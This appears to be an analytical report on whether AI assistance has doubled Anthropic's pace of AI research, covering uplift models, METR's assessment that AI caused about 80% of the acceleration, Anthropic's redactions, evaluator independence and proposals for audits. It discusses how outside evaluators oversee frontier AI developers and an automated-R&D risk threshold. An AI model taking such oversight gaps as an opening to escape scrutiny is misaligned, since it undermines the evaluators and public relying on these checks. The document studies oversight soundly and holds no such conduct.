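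In August 2026, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for an acceleration in discoveries, using public time series from cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms. This approach doesn't require guessing how long the work would have taken by hand. But the number of discoveries also rises when more people search or when they report smaller findings, so a steeper curve doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. A proof or a security flaw is also often easy to check, while a new AI training method may need weeks on thousands of chips before anyone knows whether it works at scale. Even a clear acceleration in mathematics could therefore overstate the effect of AI on the development of new models.

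### From faster researchers to faster progress

Chips are the main reason why faster researchers don't speed up progress by the same factor. They limit how many ideas a company can test, and part of the progress comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers don't enlarge. A simple model has one equation for each effect:

algorithmic progress = uplift^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

overall pace = s × algorithmic progress + (1 − s)

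All the quantities are multiples of what they would be without AI. The weight a measures how much progress depends on researchers' work, and s is the share of normal progress that comes from better algorithms. Redwood Research uses a = 0.55 and s = 2/3. With an uplift of 4 and no additional chips, algorithms improve about 2.15 times as fast, and overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast. Doubling the rate of overall progress requires an uplift of about 5.3.

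Cotra works backward from a doubling in the pace of progress, which would require algorithms to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are both uncertain. If researchers' work and experiment compute matter equally (a = 0.5), the uplift has to be the square of the algorithmic speedup, or 4 to 9.

Cotra adds that ideas get harder to find, and a company that moves faster reaches the harder ones sooner. Suppose that at the old pace the difficulty of finding improvements doubles every year, and that hiring and new chips double the research effort to match. If algorithms improve twice as fast, the difficulty quadruples in a year, and AI has to make up the shortfall. With a = 0.5, the uplift needed would rise from 4 at the start to 8 after six months and 16 after a year. Cotra therefore thinks Anthropic may by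 now need an uplift of about 10 to sustain a doubled pace.

| Estimate | Uplift needed | What it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Kwa | 3.5 | Algorithmic progress only |
| Redwood Research | 5.3 | Overall progress |
| AI Futures Project, according to Redwood Research | About 8 | Overall progress |
| Cotra | 4 to 9 at first, about 10 now | Overall progress |
| Anthropic, April 2026 | About 40 | Overall progress |

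Most of these differences are easy to explain. Kwa uses the same weight as Redwood Research but doubles only algorithmic progress, and an uplift of 3.5 would make overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. Cotra's figure is higher mostly because it accounts for ideas getting harder to find, which Redwood Research leaves out.

Anthropic's figure is much harder to reconcile with the others. The company wrote that a doubling would require an uplift "roughly an order of magnitude larger" than the fourfold gain it observed, but didn't publish its calculation. The next table shows what weight on researchers' work would give that result, again with s = 2/3 and no additional chips.

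| Weight on researchers' work | Pace with an uplift of 4 | Pace with an uplift of 12 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.50 | 1.7 | 2.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.30 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 21 |
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 39 |

Anthropic's claim corresponds to a weight of about 0.25, less than half of Redwood Research's figure and just below the 0.3 to 0.7 range that Redwood Research considers somewhat plausible. With a weight of 0.25, even the twelvefold uplift from the October polls would leave the company's pace well short of doubling, while the same uplift would nearly triple it at 0.55.

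Anthropic might have had a good reason for giving researchers' work a low weight. It argued that promising ideas need testing at scale, and faster coding doesn't make a large training run finish sooner. If researchers' work and chips are poor substitutes for each other, the weight on the work also falls as the work becomes plentiful. In one version of the model, algorithmic progress speeds up by a factor of 2 × uplift / (uplift + 1), which can never exceed 2. Without more chips, overall progress could then never be more than 1.67 times as fast. Redwood Research doubts that the limit is this tight for uplifts below about 30, but hardly anyone has tested such high values.

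AI could also make scarce chips less of a limit on research by choosing better experiments, so that researchers learn more from the same chips. Jaffe and Sherburn found that models had been improving quickly at choosing experiments since December 2025. If better choices doubled the useful information from each hour of computing, algorithms would improve about 37% faster under Redwood Research's weights, even if nobody worked any faster. Anthropic's argument from scarce chips would therefore be weaker for models that choose experiments well than it was in April 2026.

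There may also be less disagreement than the table suggests. Redwood Research notes that Anthropic might have meant an answer of 40 on its own staff survey, an answer that doesn't clearly correspond to any one kind of uplift. If staff who answered 4 were really 1.55 times as fast, the overall pace would have been only about 1.2 times the old one. Anthropic would then have been right that its pace hadn't doubled, even if it had badly underestimated the effect of a true fourfold uplift.

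### METR's estimate of AI's share

When METR examined Anthropic between August and October 2026, it had far better access than anyone who relies on these models. It judged that AI probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. Lorica adds that causes other than AI were likely more important in late 2025. The Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) was less precise, reporting that METR's researchers credited AI's help for much of the faster development.

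If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the company would be progressing 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore multiplies its pace by about 1.67 (2 / 1.2). At Redwood Research's weights, that requires an uplift of about 3.5, which seems quite possible for October, since Kwa estimated 2.5 for the spring and newer models had come out since then. A weight of 0.25 would require an uplift of 16, higher than even Anthropic's enthusiastic staff reported. METR's 80% is therefore hard to believe if one accepts Anthropic's April reasoning about scarce chips.

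The code counts fit METR's view that AI mattered less at first. With Redwood Research's weights, the uplift of 1.6 in late 2025 would have made overall progress about 19% faster, and the uplift of 2.8 in the spring would have made it about 51% faster. If Anthropic was moving 1.9 times as fast throughout, AI would explain only about a fifth of the extra pace in late 2025 and more than half by spring. AI's early share may have been even lower, because code takes months to affect a finished model. This calculation gives some support to the 80% figure but doesn't establish it, because it assumes that additional code has its usual value.

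METR's roughly fifteen interviews gave mixed support. The researcher who had started trying many more ideas described a change that would speed up a laboratory even if AI made no discoveries itself. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of it was due to AI. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who oversees Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

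Hiring alone is unlikely to explain a doubling. Cotra points out that adding people increases output less than proportionally, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have given Anthropic this speedup. Hiring could more easily explain the part of the increase that METR doesn't attribute to AI. METR reviewed Anthropic's headcount and presumably accounted for its growth, but outsiders can't check how.

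METR's conclusion is more persuasive because some of the people closest to the question had expected otherwise. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Estimates of the speedup had been rising before METR's report. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speedup at 1.5 or more in September.

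Still, METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that the researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain. METR's 80% is therefore a judgment, and it applies to a period when AI mostly helped people with their work. Researchers told METR of "signs of life" that fully autonomous contributions could come soon. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 in September and found it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

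## What outsiders can and cannot see

METR attributed most of Anthropic's faster pace to AI, relying largely on evidence that readers can't see. This problem is hard to avoid. A company can publish how fast its models are improving without helping its competitors much, but it has to describe its methods to explain why they are improving faster.

### What attribution needs and who holds it

Six kinds of records would help to separate the possible causes, and the developer holds all of them.

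| Record | What it would help to establish | What outsiders have |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of each model | Whether larger training runs caused the speedup | Estimates from chip supply and spending, which can be several times too high or too low |
| Share of compute spent on reinforcement learning | Whether the company suddenly expanded that training | Guesses |
| Ablations, in which researchers retrain a model without one of its new methods | How much each method contributed | Their own tests of published methods, on small models |
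| Scores of unreleased models | Whether the latest models continue the trend | A few scores that companies choose to publish |
| Staff numbers and roles | Whether hiring sped up research | Rough totals, but seldom the number who work on training |
| Logs of AI use | How much of the research AI does | Selected totals, such as the amount of code merged |

Public estimates of compute are good enough to show a long-run trend but not a recent change in it. Suppose that an outside estimate for any one model can be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and that a company's actual training compute grows 4-fold a year. For two models released a year apart, the estimates could imply anything from a fall of more than half to a 36-fold rise. That range includes 16-fold growth, which would be twice the normal rate on a logarithmic scale. Over four years, the same errors would put the estimated yearly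 growth between 2.3-fold and 6.9-fold.

The share of compute spending that goes to reinforcement learning is harder to estimate, and some forecasts depend on it. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that progress would slow once that share became sizable. At the growth rates in the earlier example, the share quadruples every year, so an outsider who guesses 5% when the true share is 20% will expect the slowdown a year too late.

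Anyone can test a released model, as Kinniment and colleagues did for skills relevant to AI research, but outsiders learn about AI's role inside a company mostly from what the company chooses to disclose. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* included previously unreported internal data. In August 2026 Anthropic also said that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code merged into its production software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Such totals are useful, but outsiders have to make assumptions to interpret them. To estimate researcher uplift from Anthropic's code output, Kwa (2026) first had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before, which Anthropic could check in its own files.

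### METR's access to Anthropic

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Bot Mutiny puts their time at the equivalent of two and a half full-time people, which comes to about half a person-year over the eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR's own list of what it reviewed, which Mowshowitz quotes, also includes Anthropic's analyses of the speedup it gets from AI and its forecasts for a future model.

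Lorica notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. It could analyze the data it received and question the people who produced them, but it would have had trouble noticing if Anthropic had left something out.

Anthropic paid METR nothing. It did supply free tokens, meaning free use of its models, which METR mostly spent on analyzing the data.

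METR had much narrower access in two other projects from the same months. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a different part of the August risk report.

| METR project | Main evidence | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Mythos 5.1, September | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days of testing | Could review and edit it |
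| Review of misalignment risks, October | The internal version of the risk report | Could veto or redact it, but redacted nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration, November | Extensive internal data and about fifteen interviews | Could redact non-public information, and did so extensively |

Access was widening by the end of the acceleration project. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic could still require redactions of some sensitive findings.

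### The redactions and what readers must take on trust

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help competitors move faster. METR could still share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended on the redacted material. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it couldn't describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered.

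METR's right to disclose this is valuable because, without it, readers would probably have assumed that the AECI chart was METR's main evidence, and anyone who found a flaw in the chart would have thought the flaw refuted METR's whole case.

Readers can check part of the case for a faster pace. They can redraw the AECI trend with a different breakpoint, as dprkay did, compare the trend with the public ECI, and check the calculation of how much researcher uplift a faster pace requires. They can't check the internal test scores behind the AECI or whether Anthropic chose representative benchmarks.

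Outsiders can check much less of the case for what caused the bend. METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now the main cause are redacted, as Cotra points out, and so is its analysis of possible bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz. Readers also have to take METR's finding on training compute on trust, but that finding depends on records that a careful analyst could hardly misread by enough to matter. The estimate of AI's share depends on a judgment about evidence that METR says had several plausible interpretations, so a reader who is sure of METR's honesty could still reasonably doubt the 80% figure.

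### How access changed the conclusion about August

The August risk report is the clearest case of private data changing an evaluator's conclusion. The public version put the speedup from AI at less than 2, but METR got 1.97 from a private indicator and preferred "roughly 2".

Both sides had the same numbers but disagreed about the wording. "Less than 2" is literally true of 1.97, but also of 1.2. A reader who took it to mean about 1.5 would have thought that a year at that pace brought 18 months of progress at the old rate, when the private indicator implied almost 24. According to Chan and Huamani, METR said that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring."

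The wording also hid how uncertain the answer was. If the estimate was 1.97 with a standard error of only 0.2, and errors in either direction were equally likely, there would be about a 44% chance that the true value exceeded 2. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, which lowers that probability. But readers of the public version could not have known that the estimate was close to 2.

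Private access had been less decisive for the February risk report. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes the report as relying heavily on evidence Anthropic had not published, including internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this evidence in other projects, but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

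METR thought the February report's evidence was inadequate and would probably have rejected its conclusion on that evidence alone. It still accepted that the risk was very low, based on what people had learned since the model's release, including METR's own test results. By August, outside evidence of this kind was less helpful, because outsiders can see that a model has not replaced a company's researchers but cannot distinguish a 1.5-fold speedup from a twofold one.

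### Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold

Under its rules, Anthropic considers whether it observes or expects a doubled pace of progress, and whether AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold for automated AI research among the rules that changed since the previous report. The new version took effect on July 8, a week before the date of the models that METR reviewed.

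METR thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had not taken part in the assessment or seen the unredacted report, concluded in early November that Anthropic had crossed it. That week, Anthropic stated in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner reported that Anthropic declared the threshold met later that month, based on models it had not yet built.

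The remaining dispute is therefore mainly about the date. The argument for July depends on the word "expect". Anthropic put its speedup just below 2 while it was developing stronger models, which would presumably help its researchers more. Unless it had a reason to think the speedup would stall, it should have expected to reach 2 soon.

The argument for a later date depends on the baseline, because Anthropic's figures for its old slope differ enough that the recent pace could be more or less than double. METR's confidence interval also starts at 1.5. A company that counted only what it had already observed could reasonably have answered no in July, but the rule doesn't restrict the answer to observations, so Cotra's reading fits the text better.

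A delay of a few months matters more when progress is fast. At twice the old pace, the four months from mid-July to mid-November bring as much progress as eight months did before.

### What each side gains from disclosure

Anthropic has a good reason to keep some of this evidence secret. If an ablation shows that one training method gave most of a model's gain, a competitor who reads it can skip months of failed experiments. Publishing it could therefore speed up the whole industry, which a company calling for a slower pace should want to avoid. But this argument applies to almost any evidence about causes, and outsiders can't check whether it justifies a particular redaction.

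The company also has reasons to look both fast and safe. Rapid progress appeals to investors, and Anthropic was preparing what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to Chan and Huamani. Rapid progress also supports chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that AI companies need to slow down. But a doubled pace triggers Anthropic's own threshold, so a figure just under 2 was convenient in August. The wording in the S-1 may also reflect legal pressure, because investors can sue a company that omits a known risk from such a filing.

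These motives don't explain everything Anthropic does. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz credits the company with revealing a lot that it didn't have to, some of it alarming, but only if it isn't silently leaving out the worst.

METR depends on access that Anthropic can withdraw. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), published before the assessment came out, argued that METR isn't independent enough to be an auditor. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has only about 35 employees and that free tokens are worth real money. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND program that, according to Gyges, got its money from Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic.

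Anthropic's standard for evaluators rules out holding equity in the company or depending on it financially or operationally. METR is reasonably independent financially. METR's *Updates* lists about $71 million in funding commitments over six months of 2026, and METR has worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as well as Anthropic. Its operational independence is less clear, because only Anthropic can provide Anthropic's internal data.

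METR published a conclusion that contradicted Anthropic's public report, which is some evidence of its independence. The evidence is weak, because "twice as fast" is not clearly bad news for a company about to sell shares. Publishing a finding that progress had slowed, or that Anthropic had broken a safety commitment, would be stronger evidence.

### What better data would answer

The easiest way to show outsiders more would be to publish loss curves, as OpenAI and Anthropic have each done once. A curve over time can show whether base models are improving faster, but not why. Plotting loss against training compute, as Raschka suggests, would separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. A company could keep the absolute amount of compute private by giving each model's compute as a multiple of its first model's. The chart would still miss most gains from reinforcement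 learning, and it couldn't show whether people or AI systems had found the better methods.

Standard metrics for automated AI research would give more direct evidence of AI's role. Companies could report the same few measures at fixed intervals, such as how often AI completes real research tasks without help, how much compute goes to experiments, and how much faster researchers think they work with AI. The definitions would have to stay the same, because a change in a survey question can look like a change in uplift. Redwood Research wants Anthropic to publish the wording of its survey question, how long people spent answering, and the precise estimates of key people such as Jared Kaplan. In its review of the February report, METR asked for larger samples and finer answer options.

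These metrics would help measure how much AI speeds up researchers. AI's effect on progress also depends on how much researchers' work matters compared with chips, so companies would need to report their compute for experiments and the results of ablations too, at least to an auditor.

Outsiders can gather some evidence without a company's permission, as METR did when it checked whether published discoveries were accelerating. That approach can show whether AI speeds up fields where results are public, but not whether it speeds up the training of Anthropic's next model.

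Regular outside audits could cover the most causes, because an auditor can see confidential records and publish only the conclusion. Anthropic has signed a White House accord in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said he supports giving evaluators employee-like access. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. An auditor who ran the same calculation on the same kinds of records every six months could show whether growth in compute, hiring or reinforcement learning had changed, even if the public saw only ratios.

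Estimating AI's share takes judgment, so a second team should examine the same evidence without knowing the first team's answer. If METR said 80% and the other team said 40%, readers would know that the records aren't enough to determine the share. Agreement between the two teams would be more reassuring than a longer report from METR alone.

Audits would also be more credible if companies couldn't end them at will. Gyges wants oversight imposed by the government, or at least a contract that gives a real auditor enforceable powers. Mowshowitz supports the writer Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena could give legislators the redacted evidence, but they would see it only once and would need experts to interpret it.

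Even complete records don't show how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company could get closer to an answer by randomly assigning some research projects to its newest model and others to a model from six months earlier, then comparing how long equally useful results take. METR's pilot with Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Fable 5 did this for one small task. On real projects, the comparison would take researchers' time and cover only a few months, but it would measure how much a newer model speeds up the company's own research without relying on anyone's guesses.
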